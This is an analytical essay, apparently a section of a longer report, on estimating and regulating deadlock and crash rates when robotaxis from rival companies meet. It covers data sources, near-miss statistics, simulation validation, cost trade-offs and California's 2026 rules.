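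Reports of stopped cars are more useful for counting deadlocks. The California Public Utilities Commission, which controls where robotaxi services can expand in the state, decided in 2024 to collect data on stoppages in driverless service. These data would also include breakdowns, queues and cars waiting for remote staff, so an analyst would need to know what each car was waiting for to pick out the deadlocks. If the two cars in a deadlock belonged to different companies, the analyst would also have to match two reports by time and place.

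Company safety reports give crashes per mile. For example, Waymo reports 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to December 2025, compared with 1.98 for the average human driver in its benchmark (*Data*). When two Waymos meet, the company has both cars' logs and could count the encounter and its outcome, but it doesn't publish such counts.

Police and fire dispatch logs record blockages that delay a crew or prompt someone to call. The driver who said two Waymos had trapped her at a traffic light called 911, so her case probably left an entry, but two empty robotaxis stuck on a quiet street at three in the morning might not. The logs can also include blockages that aren't deadlocks. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopping mid-ride across the city, and a log from that night could list dozens of blocked streets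 but no deadlocks.

| Record | Identifies the other car's driving system? | Includes deadlocks? | Counts encounters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | only if the narrative mentions it | no | no |
| California crash reports | not reliably | no | no |
| California stoppage reports | not directly | mixed with other stoppages | no |
| Company safety reports | no | no | no |
| Police and fire logs | perhaps the company, not the software | only if someone called or a crew noticed | no |

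### What general crash rates leave out

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Of the 186, 149 involved a passenger vehicle, 11 a heavy truck and two a first-responder vehicle. Just over 80% caused no apparent injury.

Any of those 149 passenger vehicles could have been another robotaxi. If, hypothetically, two of them were, and collisions between robotaxis then became three times as common, the county's total would rise from 186 to 190, an increase too small to notice.

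The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the crashes. Most of these were probably ordinary traffic accidents, such as the one in which a truck hit a Waymo waiting at a light. But if a human driver ran into the back of a robotaxi stuck in a deadlock, that crash would also go into the "stopped" category, and the statistics would not show the deadlock that led to it.

Waymo's reported crashes statewide fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Better software may explain much of this, but the narrower federal reporting rules probably explain some of it. Neither rate covers encounters between robotaxis separately.

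Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports 572 crashes involving automated vehicles in California by 19 November, 536 of them involving a Waymo. Because so few crashes involved other companies' vehicles, these data would be a poor basis for studying encounters between rival companies' cars, even if they identified both driving systems.

The IIHS study compares Waymo with human drivers more carefully. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies have had to report almost everything. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the narratives in the federal reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded events on private property, events with a human driving and events that weren't really crashes. Of the 736 incidents that remained, 22% were ones where a reasonable person would have called the police, or might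 have.

On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. Domonoske points out that the human benchmark includes very bad drivers. Many safety experts would prefer a stricter benchmark.

The police test makes the comparison fairer but excludes the light contacts that two slow, cautious robotaxis seem most likely to have. A scrape like the possible one in San Francisco might not meet the test. The data end in 2024, before Tesla began driverless service, and include no driverless freeway driving. Only Waymo published the mileage needed for the comparison.

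Squaring this result to estimate crashes between two Waymos works only if each car independently prevents its own share of crashes. If a Waymo has 32% as many crashes as a human driver, squaring gives 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%, as many crashes when two Waymos meet. But two cars with the same software can share a blind spot or both decide to go, and how often that happens can't be estimated from measurements made mostly among human drivers.

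### Videos that people choose to post

*First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes the October standoff between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Cybercab in Austin as the first three-way showdown on film, after several "duels". About a week later, a passenger posted photos of a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos. Nobody knows how many times robotaxis passed each other in Austin without trouble, so two standoffs in such a short time are not enough to estimate how often they happen.

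Such clips can make standoffs look far more common than they are. As an invented example, suppose a million encounters include 100 standoffs, and people post videos of one in five standoffs but only one in 100,000 smooth encounters. The internet then has 20 clips of standoffs and about ten of smooth encounters. Two-thirds of the clips show a standoff, although standoffs occur in only 1 in 10,000 encounters.

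Trends in the number of posted clips are also unreliable. If people post one in five standoffs at first but only one in 50 once the novelty wears off, the number of standoff clips will fall from 20 to four even if standoffs double from 100 to 200.

Clips that companies publish have a different bias. Both encounters Tesla published show a Tesla braking for a rival's car, and viewers can't tell how much footage the company left out.

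A video can still prove that something is possible, which is useful when nobody has thought to test for it. The Austin video, for example, is a reason to simulate a Waymo facing a car that looks the same from both ends. Researchers would need other data to find out how often that meeting goes wrong.

### What an encounter log should contain

To estimate a rate, companies would have to log every encounter, including the uneventful ones. A usable entry would contain the following.

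| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Pairing | both companies and both software versions |
| Place | street type, width, slope, parked cars, light and weather |
| Right of way | which car had it, if either did |
| Trajectories | position, heading and speed of both cars, ten times a second |
| Duration | from when the first car would have entered the contested space until the last one left it |
| Outcome | cooperative, deadlock, livelock, collision with severity, blocked for another reason, or undetermined |
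| Human help | remote advice, remote driving, a safety driver, or someone on the street |

The rule for starting a log entry matters most. If a car saves data only when it brakes hard or waits for a long time, the log will leave out encounters that went smoothly. A better rule is to start an entry whenever two cars are projected to pass through the same space within, say, five seconds of each other. All companies need to use the same rule, or the one with the broadest definition of an encounter will appear to have the lowest failure rate.

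The data would need little storage. A 30-second encounter between two cars needs 600 position records. At 50 bytes each, the records for the 1.36 million encounters in the earlier Waymo estimate would take up about 40 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. A company that wanted to share less could limit full trajectories to encounters with waits over ten seconds and a random 1% of the rest, as long as it still counted every encounter.

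Encounters between cars from rival companies are harder to log, because neither car can record the other's software version. Each company would have to send its record of the encounter to a third party, which would match the two records by time and place. Companies could use arbitrary labels for their software versions, since analysts only need to know when the software changed. Exact places and times can reveal where passengers went, so the third party should publish only the street type and the hour.

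Somebody would also have to check that companies log honestly. The Los Angeles Times reports that sceptics see an incentive for companies to leave out or misclassify incidents. A camera above one busy junction could help, because a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab are easy to tell apart by eye. An observer would count every meeting in the camera's view over a month and compare the total with the companies' logs for that junction. The footage wouldn't show remote help or software versions, but the comparison would reveal encounters missing from the logs.

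### Measuring near misses

Even a complete log would contain few collisions, so analysts also infer collision risk from *surrogate measures*, quantities that describe near misses. The two most common are both lengths of time.

*Time to collision* is how long two vehicles would take to touch if both kept their current speed and direction. If two robotaxis approach each other head-on in a narrow street, 20 metres apart and each moving at 5 metres per second, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the time to collision is two seconds. The value changes during an encounter, and analysts usually keep the lowest one.

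*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one vehicle leaving the shared space and the other entering it. If the first car leaves a crossing at 12.0 seconds and the second enters at 13.1 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.1 seconds. Calculating it requires no assumption about what the cars would have done, but it is defined only when both cars pass through the same space.

Neither measure detects deadlocks. Two cars stopped nose to nose aren't closing the gap between them, so they have no finite time to collision, and they have no post-encroachment time until one gets through. A deadlock would therefore look safe by both measures. The natural near-miss measure for deadlock is how long the cars waited before one moved.

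A short gap also doesn't indicate the same risk for every pairing. Two cars that exchange plans by radio might safely cross half a second apart because each can plan around the other's exact movements, while two cars that rely only on their sensors might avoid a collision at that gap only by luck. Analysts therefore have to check for each pairing whether shorter gaps go with more collisions.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

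Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme events. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. Traffic researchers use it to estimate how often two cars will collide from how often the gap between them gets very small.

In an invented record of 100,000 crossing encounters, 200 have a post-encroachment time below one second, and none ends in contact. For each of these 200 near misses, let *y* be the amount by which the gap fell short of one second, so that a gap of 0.7 seconds gives *y* = 0.3. Contact corresponds to *y* = 1. Under fairly general conditions, values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that a near miss exceeds *y* is

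(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* sets the typical size of the shortfall, and *ξ* sets how quickly the probability drops for extreme cases. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*).

Suppose the near misses fall short of one second by 0.15 seconds on average, and the best fit is *σ* = 0.15 and *ξ* = 0. For each near miss, the chance that the shortfall reaches a full second, meaning the cars touch, is then e^(−1/0.15), or about 1.3 in 1,000. Since 1 encounter in 500 is a near miss, the estimated collision probability is about 2.5 in a million encounters. The rule of three would give only an upper bound of 30 in a million from the same collision-free record.

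The estimate depends heavily on *ξ*, as the next table shows with *σ* held at 0.15.

| *ξ* | Chance that a near miss is a contact | Collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.7 in 100,000 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 6 in 1,000 | 12 |

With 200 near misses, the 95% interval for *ξ* is roughly −0.14 to 0.14, so the data can't distinguish between the last three rows, whose collision rates differ by a factor of more than 300. Publishing only the estimate of 2.5 would hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

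Small errors in position matter too. At 5 metres per second, an error of half a metre changes the measured gap by 0.1 seconds, which is large compared with an average shortfall of 0.15 seconds.

The most serious problem is that the calculation treats crashes as extreme near misses, produced by the same process. This may be reasonable when two cars misjudge each other's speed. But if one car doesn't detect the other at all, in low sun for example, it won't brake, and the resulting crash comes from a different process than the 200 near misses did. A fleet could have this fault and still have very few close passes.

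Waiting times have the same problem. Most long waits may happen because two cars hesitate before one goes, while a true deadlock happens because each car's rules require it to wait for the other. If so, the distribution of ordinary waits is little help in estimating how often cars would wait forever. Mixing pairings or software versions also breaks the calculation, because the near misses then come from several distributions, and the one with the longest tail may contribute only a few of them.

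### Staging encounters on a test track

A test track can produce the rare situations on purpose with real cars. To stage the narrow-street encounter, a team would do the following:

1. Mark out the street, with foam dummies in place of the parked cars.
2. Put one robotaxi at each end and let both companies map the track as they would a new district.
3. Release the cars at set times so that they reach the narrow part a chosen interval apart.
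4. Record both cars with equipment that belongs to neither company.
5. Repeat with different arrival gaps, light and positions of the dummies.

The big advantage over simulation is that nobody has to hand over any code. Each company brings its own car, with real cameras and laser scanners, and the car's software reacts to a real rival. Feng, Sun and colleagues surrounded a real car on a track with simulated traffic, which is cheaper, but the researchers' model controls the other vehicles.

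Track testing is slow. At five minutes a run, a team can complete 96 runs in an eight-hour day and 960 in two working weeks. If none of those 960 runs ended in deadlock, the upper bound on the deadlock rate would be about 1 in 320. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 runs without a deadlock, which would take well over a year of working days.

The track is therefore more useful for checking a simulator in the situations where it predicts trouble. In the invented table of arrival gaps from the previous section, the simulated cars deadlocked in 3% of runs when they arrived less than half a second apart. On the track, 300 such runs take about three days and should produce about nine deadlocks. If they produce none, the simulator is almost certainly wrong for these cases, because a true rate of 3% would give no deadlocks in 300 runs only about one time in 10,000.

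The runs may be less independent than this calculation assumes. The same two cars on the same dummy street will tend to behave similarly each time, so varying the layout helps more than adding runs. If a safety driver brakes to prevent a crash, the team also won't know what would have happened otherwise. It could estimate this by restarting a simulation from the moment of the takeover, but then part of the test would again depend on the simulator. Companies may prepare their cars for a track they know, so the team should keep some of the layouts secret until the day of the test.

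### Carrying a simulated rate to the road

A claim such as "these two cars will deadlock in 2 of 10,000 encounters, because they did so in simulation" depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

1. *The simulated cars run the same software as the real ones.* Rival companies don't share their code, and a new release can make last month's simulation out of date.
2. *The simulated sensors make the same mistakes as real ones.* Many simulators give each car an exact list of nearby objects, so they would never produce a car that mistakes the front of a Zoox for its rear.
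3. *The starting situations are as common in the simulation as on the street.* Nobody publishes how common they are. Scenes taken from recordings of human drivers also leave out places where robotaxis gather, such as depots.
4. *Everyone else on the street behaves realistically.* A cyclist may squeeze between two waiting cars, or a van driver may get out and wave one of them through.
5. *The outcomes mean the same thing in both places.* Real robotaxis can call remote staff and simulated ones usually can't, so a simulated deadlock may correspond to a 40-second wait and a support request on the road.
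6. *The simulator is right for the right reasons.* Two errors can cancel out in the total and reappear when conditions change.

The last premise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose half of all encounters happen on one-lane streets and half at junctions. The simulator predicts 20 deadlocks per 10,000 encounters on one-lane streets and 4 at junctions, but the real rates are 4 and 20. Both average 12 per 10,000, so the totals would match exactly. The simulator would still predict far too few deadlocks for a city where most encounters happen at junctions.

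An encounter log would allow a stronger check. The researcher runs the simulator many times from the positions and speeds at the start of each logged encounter, then compares the runs with the log on the outcome, which car went first, how long the encounter took and how close the cars came. The last three vary in every encounter, so a few hundred encounters are enough to reveal large errors, whereas comparing deadlocks requires a log long enough to contain them. The check has to use encounters that were not used to tune the simulator.

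Even a good road record allows only a rough check of the failure rate itself. If 10,000 real encounters include 12 deadlocks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 21 per 10,000, so a simulator that predicted any rate in that range would pass.

### Combining simulated and real counts

A researcher who has both simulated and real encounters still has to decide how much weight to give the simulated ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one pairing deadlocks 4 times in 20,000 simulated encounters and 12 times in 10,000 real ones.

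A Bayesian estimate begins with a *prior*, which represents what the researcher believed before seeing the data. A common choice for a probability is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which has about as much influence as one earlier encounter with half a deadlock in it. If each simulated encounter counts as a fraction *w* of a real one, the estimated deadlock probability is

(0.5 + 12 + 4*w*)/(1 + 10,000 + 20,000*w*)

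At a weight of 5%, the 20,000 simulated encounters count as 1,000 encounters with 0.2 deadlocks. The estimate is 12.7/11,001, or about 0.00115. At full weight it is 16.5/30,001, or about 0.00055.

| Weight of simulation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00125 | 0.0007 to 0.0020 |
| 5% | 0.00115 | 0.0006 to 0.0019 |
| 25% | 0.00090 | 0.0005 to 0.0014 |
| 100% | 0.00055 | 0.0003 to 0.0008 |

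The full-weight estimate, which treats simulated and real encounters as equivalent, has the narrowest interval but is the least believable. The real cars deadlocked at six times the simulated rate. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large in the simulator's favour would occur less than once in 1,000 times. Combining the encounters at full weight hides this difference and produces an interval that excludes the rate observed on the road. The researcher should first find out why the simulator misses so many deadlocks.

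Another weakness of a fixed percentage is that a researcher can easily run enough simulated encounters to outweigh the road data. If the researcher ran 20 million of them and saw 4,000 deadlocks, the same simulated rate as before, the runs would count as a million encounters even at 5% weight. The estimate would fall to 0.00021 without any new evidence from the road. It is safer to cap the simulation's total weight, for example at 1,000 encounters however many runs there are, and to set the cap before looking at the results. The simulator's accuracy for earlier pairings is a reasonable basis for choosing the cap.

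For a pairing that has never met on the road, the researcher could try correcting the simulated rate instead. If the simulator produced 3 deadlocks per 10,000 for the new pairing, multiplying by six would give 18 per 10,000. This assumes that the simulator misses the same proportion of deadlocks for every pairing. That would be wrong if, for instance, most of the missed deadlocks came from one car's unusual shape. The factor of six is also uncertain, because it comes from only 16 deadlocks. Its 95% interval runs from just under 2 to about 25, so the corrected rate could be anything from about 5 to 75 per 10,000.

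## From probabilities to deployment recommendations

An estimate as wide as 5 to 75 deadlocks per 10,000 encounters can be precise enough for a decision if the decision would be the same at both ends of the range. To check this, a company or regulator has to put a number on how bad each outcome is.

### What a deadlock has to cost

Suppose a developer can choose between two settings for how its cars behave on narrow streets. The probabilities and costs here are invented.

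| Setting | Deadlock | Crash | Expected cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001*D* + $0.10 |
| Cautious | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01*D* + $0.01 |

Here *D* is the cost of a deadlock, and a crash costs $100,000 on average. The two settings cost the same when 0.009*D* = $0.09, or *D* = $10. If a deadlock costs more than that, the assertive setting is cheaper. A developer who chooses it accepts one extra crash for every 10,000 deadlocks avoided.

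If two empty robotaxis deadlock at three in the morning and block nobody, the cost is little more than a remote assistant's time. If they hold up ten drivers for five minutes each, those drivers lose 50 minutes in total, worth about $17 at $20 an hour. The best setting could therefore depend on the street and the time of day. But busy streets also have more cyclists and pedestrians, so crashes there may cost more. If the average crash costs $1 million, the break-even point rises to $100.

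The developer can measure the difference in deadlocks with a few thousand encounters, but the difference in crashes, which affects the break-even point just as much, is far harder to measure. If the assertive setting's true crash rate were 5 per million encounters, a deadlock would have to cost about $54 to justify using that setting.

### What the sum leaves out

If delays and crashes are both converted to dollars and added up, enough saved time can justify any number of injuries. If a deadlock costs $30, the assertive setting saves $270,000 per million encounters and adds $90,000 in crashes. Many people would reject that trade if the crashes hurt someone. A regulator could instead set a limit on injuries and let companies minimise delay among the settings that stay below it.

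The injury limit should specify whether it applies per encounter or per year. A limit of one injury per 10 million encounters allows one injury every ten years in a city with a million encounters a year, but ten injuries a year in a city with 100 million. A fixed yearly limit would allow fewer injuries per encounter as fleets grew. Either limit should also count crashes in which a human driver hits a deadlocked car, because otherwise the cautious setting will look safer than it is.

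Deadlocks cost more on average if some of them delay emergency vehicles. If 1 in 10,000 deadlocks delays an ambulance and the harm to the patient is valued at $500,000, the average deadlock costs an extra $50. This raises the cost of a $5 deadlock to $55, which makes the assertive setting cheaper. Fire crews had trouble with robotaxis even when fleets were much smaller than they are now. Koopman (2023) told a House hearing that driverless robotaxis had run over charged fire hoses.

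Clearing the road for the ambulance would be better than making every car more assertive. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and to have staff who can move a car or let an official move it. Companies must also order their fleets out of an area within two minutes of an official's message. That order won't free two cars facing each other with traffic behind them, so somebody still has to decide which one reverses.

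The people who gain time from an assertive car may not be the ones who bear the risk. Its passengers arrive sooner, but a cyclist beside it gets only the added danger. Companies can also make their cars too cautious. A company that counts only its own passengers' delay, at $2 per deadlock, will choose the cautious setting even if the drivers stuck behind lose another $28. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) proposes regulation to make robotaxi companies account for costs such as congestion. A city could do this by charging for each minute that a robotaxi blocks a lane, but high charges for blocking combined with low penalties for crashes would push developers towards the assertive setting.

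### Deciding on an upper bound

An average is usually good enough for deadlocks, because each one does little harm and the company can soon change the setting. The upper bound is a better guide for crashes, because an injury can't be undone and, when no crashes have been observed, the average depends mostly on the starting assumption. With the prior used earlier, which contains half an imaginary event, a million encounters without a crash give an average of 0.5 crashes per million. The upper bound is 3 per million. If the highest acceptable rate is 1 per million, the pairing fails on the upper bound even though its average is within the limit.

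A system needs 3 million encounters without a crash to pass on the bound. This requirement is hard for good systems to meet too, as the table shows.

| True crash rate | Chance of no crash in 3 million encounters |
|---|---|
| Equal to the ceiling | 5% |
| Half the ceiling | 22% |
| A tenth of the ceiling | 74% |
| A hundredth of the ceiling | 97% |

A company whose cars crash at half the permitted rate would therefore fail this test 78% of the time. It can keep testing and pass if it has only one crash in about 4.7 million encounters. The regulator should set in advance the numbers of encounters at which results are checked, because a company that can check after every encounter and stop as soon as it passes has more chances to get an unsafe system approved by luck.

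Deciding on the bound also favours large fleets, which reach 3 million encounters sooner. A newcomer with safer cars could fail for lack of data. This is a drawback, but deciding on the average would let a company pass with hardly any evidence.

### When another test is worth the delay

Suppose a company wants to enter a district where a rival already operates, and expects 1,000 encounters a day with the rival's cars. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the two programs have conflicting habits. Each deadlock costs $50, and the service is worth $500 a day before deadlocks.

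| The two programs are | Deadlock probability | Deadlocks a day | Net value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| compatible (90% likely) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | $450 |
| incompatible (10% likely) | 1 in 20 | 50 | −$2,000 |

A three-day track test with 300 runs would produce about 15 deadlocks if the programs were incompatible and usually none if they were compatible, so it would almost certainly show which is true. The delay costs 0.9 × $450 × 3, or $1,215, on average. Launching without the test loses an average of 0.1 × $2,000, or $200, a day until the company notices the problem and withdraws. The test is therefore worth the delay only if noticing and withdrawing would take more than six days, and with 50 deadlocks a day, the company should notice on the first afternoon.

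If the 10% risk is instead that the cars crash once in 10,000 encounters, the first crash would take ten days on average, and the company might dismiss it as bad luck. At $100,000 per crash, the expected loss is $1,000 a day, which would justify a longer delay for testing. But 300 track runs wouldn't be worth waiting for, because even an incompatible pair would get through them without a crash 97% of the time, so the result would be unlikely to change the decision. Simulating 30,000 encounters would produce at least one crash from such a pair with 95% probability, if the simulator reproduces the fault.

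### Five remedies and the evidence for them

Changing how assertive the cars are isn't the only way to reduce deadlocks. The table compares five other remedies.

| Remedy | Main weakness | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| A common tie-breaking rule | the cars may disagree about the facts | the same encounters with and without the rule, and how often the two cars reach different answers |
| Messages between vehicles | covers only cars that use the same standard | the same pairing with messages on, off, late and missing |
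| Remote assistance | too many cars may call at once | waiting times on the worst days, not on average |
| Fleet spacing | leaves the probability per encounter unchanged | encounters per day before and after |
| Shared simulation between companies | the simulator may be wrong | its predictions compared with encounters logged later |

The earlier rule that the car nearer a passing place pulls in could have a backup for when the two distances are within five metres of each other, with the car with the lower plate number going first. Cars with good cameras could apply both rules without a radio. They would still disagree near the five-metre threshold, for instance if one measures a difference of 4.9 metres and the other 5.1. With the payoffs in the earlier game of chicken, going first is worthwhile only if the other car wrongly goes too in no more than about 1 in 500 encounters. Testers would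 have to show that such disagreements are rarer than that.

Messages can remove much of the disagreement. In Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, in *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules*, each car repeatedly goes through these steps:

1. It broadcasts its position, speed and planned path.
2. It finds the zones where its path conflicts with another car's. For each zone, the car that will arrive first gets priority.
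3. It broadcasts its own part of the wait-for graph and combines it with the parts from the other cars.
4. If the whole graph contains a closed circle, the cars break it.
5. A car without priority keeps far enough from the zone to be able to stop.

The third step is necessary because sensible decisions about pairs can still add up to a circle, as at the four-way stop.

The stopping distance in the last step is *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*), where *v* is the car's speed, *a* its acceleration, *b* its braking deceleration and *ρ* the longest delay before a message arrives. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates until it receives the message that the other has stopped. At 5 metres per second, with acceleration of 2 and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.2 seconds gives about 3.5 metres and a delay of one second gives about 10 metres. Half the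 combined length of the two vehicles must be added to this distance, because the method measures from their centres.

Khayatian and colleagues prove that a car that keeps this distance won't hit the car with priority, even if that car brakes unexpectedly. The proof assumes that every car is connected. If only two of a city's four companies exchanged messages, they would cover three of the ten possible pairings, counting those between cars of the same company. It is unclear whether any rival robotaxi companies now exchange messages on the road or test their cars together, and California's deployment rules don't require them to report whether they do.

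Remote assistance works until many cars need it at once. Suppose 4,000 robotaxis each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes three minutes. This keeps 20 assistants busy on average, so a company might employ 30. If a power cut makes 1,000 cars ask for help at once, those 30 assistants need 100 minutes to answer them all. When two cars that meet belong to rival companies, their assistants could both tell their cars to back up, or both wait, so the companies would need a direct line to each other.

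A police officer at the scene can't always resolve the situation either. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer waved a Waymo to a stop in May 2026, but after cross-traffic briefly hid him, the car rolled forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo has since updated the software.

The simplest remedy is to space out a fleet's cars. If a company sends half as many cars down a one-lane street, its cars meet each other about a quarter as often there and meet a rival's cars half as often. Two companies could also agree to use the street in one direction only. The cars would not learn to settle who goes first from either measure, and there would be fewer encounters to learn from.

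### Templeton's proposal

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, proposed a way to agree on such rules in 4brad's *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code*, first published in 2020. He argues that traffic law has to control a billion human drivers, but a city will have only a handful of driving systems, so their developers can all meet with regulators and work out what to do in each situation.

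The law could be reduced to two principles, to be safe and to share the road, and a court or similar body would decide whether a practice violates them. Developers would agree on courtesies, such as taking turns in a merge, and refine them at regular meetings. The cars wouldn't need to exchange radio messages, because each would apply the agreed rules to what its sensors detect.

Templeton would enforce cooperation through *tit for tat*, which means cooperating until the other side doesn't, then refusing to cooperate until it reforms. If one company's car cuts in on another's, the second car would report it, and every fleet in the agreement would stop doing favours for the offending company's cars. The fleets would still obey the law but wouldn't make room for those cars. He would extend this to human drivers by remembering their number plates. Regulators would mainly have to stop the agreement's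 members from ganging up on everyone else.

The punishment works less well against large fleets. Templeton makes an exception for a fleet that forms the majority of cars on the road, but a fleet with a smaller share of traffic can also make the punishment uneven. A company with 90% of a city's robotaxis meets rivals in only 10% of its robotaxi encounters, so it loses little if they stop making room for it. If it stops making room for a small rival, that affects 90% of the rival's robotaxi encounters. The agreement could then become a way to keep newcomers out.

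If a fleet has 1,000 encounters a day and misreads 1 in 1,000 polite manoeuvres as selfish, it will make about one such mistake a day, so fleets should respond to the rate of bad behaviour rather than to a single event. A car that refuses to make room on a one-lane street also blocks itself. Ezzat Elokda of ETH Zurich comments below the post that yielding across a whole population is much more complex than the textbook game, and his group is studying a "karma" system for it.

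Simulation, which Templeton's post doesn't mention, would give the people in the room evidence to discuss rather than just opinions. They could simulate a proposed rule with sealed copies of each company's software and compare the deadlocks, crashes and waiting times with those under the existing rule. They could also add false accusations to see whether one misunderstanding makes two fleets retaliate against each other for weeks.

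### A staged plan

A city could admit a second company by opening one kind of street to it at a time. The thresholds below are illustrations, and a city would have to choose its own. Density means the second company's cars per square kilometre. For comparison, Bloomberg's estimates imply about 1.4 Waymos per square kilometre in San Francisco and 0.6 in Phoenix.

| Stage | Where the two companies' cars may meet | Maximum density | Evidence that opens the next stage |
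|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simulator and test track | – | simulated deadlock bound below 1 in 10,000 on two-lane streets, and track results that agree |
| 2 | two-lane streets, with safety drivers | 0.1 | 3,000 logged encounters without a deadlock or a takeover to prevent a crash |
| 3 | two-lane streets, driverless | 0.5 | 30,000 encounters, and a deadlock bound below 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | one-lane streets by day, driverless | 0.5 | 3,000 encounters on such streets, and a deadlock bound below 1 in 1,000 |
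| 5 | all approved streets and hours | up to 50% more each quarter | none, but logging continues |

The pairing goes back a stage if someone is injured in an encounter between the two companies' cars, if a deadlock delays an emergency vehicle, or if deadlocks are clearly too common. On two-lane streets, five deadlocks in a block of 10,000 encounters would be enough, because a pairing that deadlocks once in 10,000 encounters would produce five or more less than 1% of the time. The restriction should apply only on the type of street where the problem happened, and to both companies until the logs show which car caused it.

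The density limit keeps a fault from causing too many failures before anyone understands it. If both fleets grow by 50%, they meet 2.25 times as often, so there are 2.25 times as many deadlocks a day even if the probability of deadlock per meeting stays the same. A company also needs density limits after each software update, because its own cars meet each other.

If the newcomer has 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day and meet a rival's car every 100 miles, the third stage takes 200 days, and both companies will have changed their software several times before it ends. After each update, they could rerun the logged encounters in the simulator and stay at their current stage if the results didn't change. They could also arrange meetings between empty cars at night, though the results would need weighting.

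A plan this strict could keep useful services off the road. According to a comment on 4brad, small early deployments need some leeway, as student drivers do, because companies find and correct faults through their mistakes. The plan allows that leeway for deadlocks, which usually do little harm, but not for injuries.

### What regulators can require at the end of 2026

In the United States, the federal government traditionally sets vehicle safety standards, states issue driver's licences and local governments regulate road use, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). The boundaries between these responsibilities are in dispute as robotaxis spread.

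California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three steps: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and commercial service. Ordinary cars need 50,000 test miles at each of the first two steps. Companies must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their cars are safe enough.

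Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says California will be the only state to require a specific number of miles. The required mileage is far too low to prove safety, and it provides even less evidence about how rival companies' cars interact. If a car met a rival's car once every 100 miles, it would have 500 encounters in 50,000 miles. Even if none ended in deadlock, that would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 170 on the probability of deadlock.

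The deployment rules don't require tests against other automated vehicles. A company must amend its permit before it adds a road type, an area, a vehicle model or new hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. That list doesn't include new software, a larger fleet or the arrival of a competitor, although each changes which driving systems meet or how often. The DMV can request any additional information it considers necessary to assess safety, so it could probably request cross-play results without a new law. Companies might not volunteer them, since practitioners at one car maker gave deadlock a low priority.

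The new quarterly reports are more useful. Companies must report each car's mileage and every *immobilization*, and for robotaxis they must include the time and coordinates, which an analyst could use to match two companies' reports of the same standoff. When the DMV investigates an incident, it can also ask for the software version and the other vehicles involved. The required data recorder is less helpful because it has to save the 30 seconds before a collision, and a deadlock doesn't trigger it.

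The DMV can reduce the number of a company's cars in one area, restrict them to certain road types or hours, or require a person aboard. A staged plan needs these powers. Companies must also tell local authorities in advance which roads they will use and when, so a city can see where two fleets will overlap.

A robotaxi company needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules don't change the commission's requirements, as Inside Global Tech notes. In August 2026, the commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The DMV had already approved the area and the vehicle.

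Federal regulators can demand crash reports and oversee recalls. The SELF-DRIVE Act, which was before Congress in May 2026, would bar states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system if its manufacturer had developed a safety case. Sidley considered the bill's prospects uncertain. If it passed, a state might have trouble requiring cross-play tests that the federal government didn't require.

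Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard doesn't specifically cover encounters between two automated cars, although the detailed rules made under the Act could. The European Union adopted a regulation in 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles, and United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a much narrower function than driving a robotaxi. It is unclear whether the current test procedures under either regulation include an encounter between two automated vehicles.

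### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways. The case concerned construction zones and a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them. It shows how a regulator can act without an estimated probability, although it didn't involve two robotaxis with conflicting plans for which should go first.

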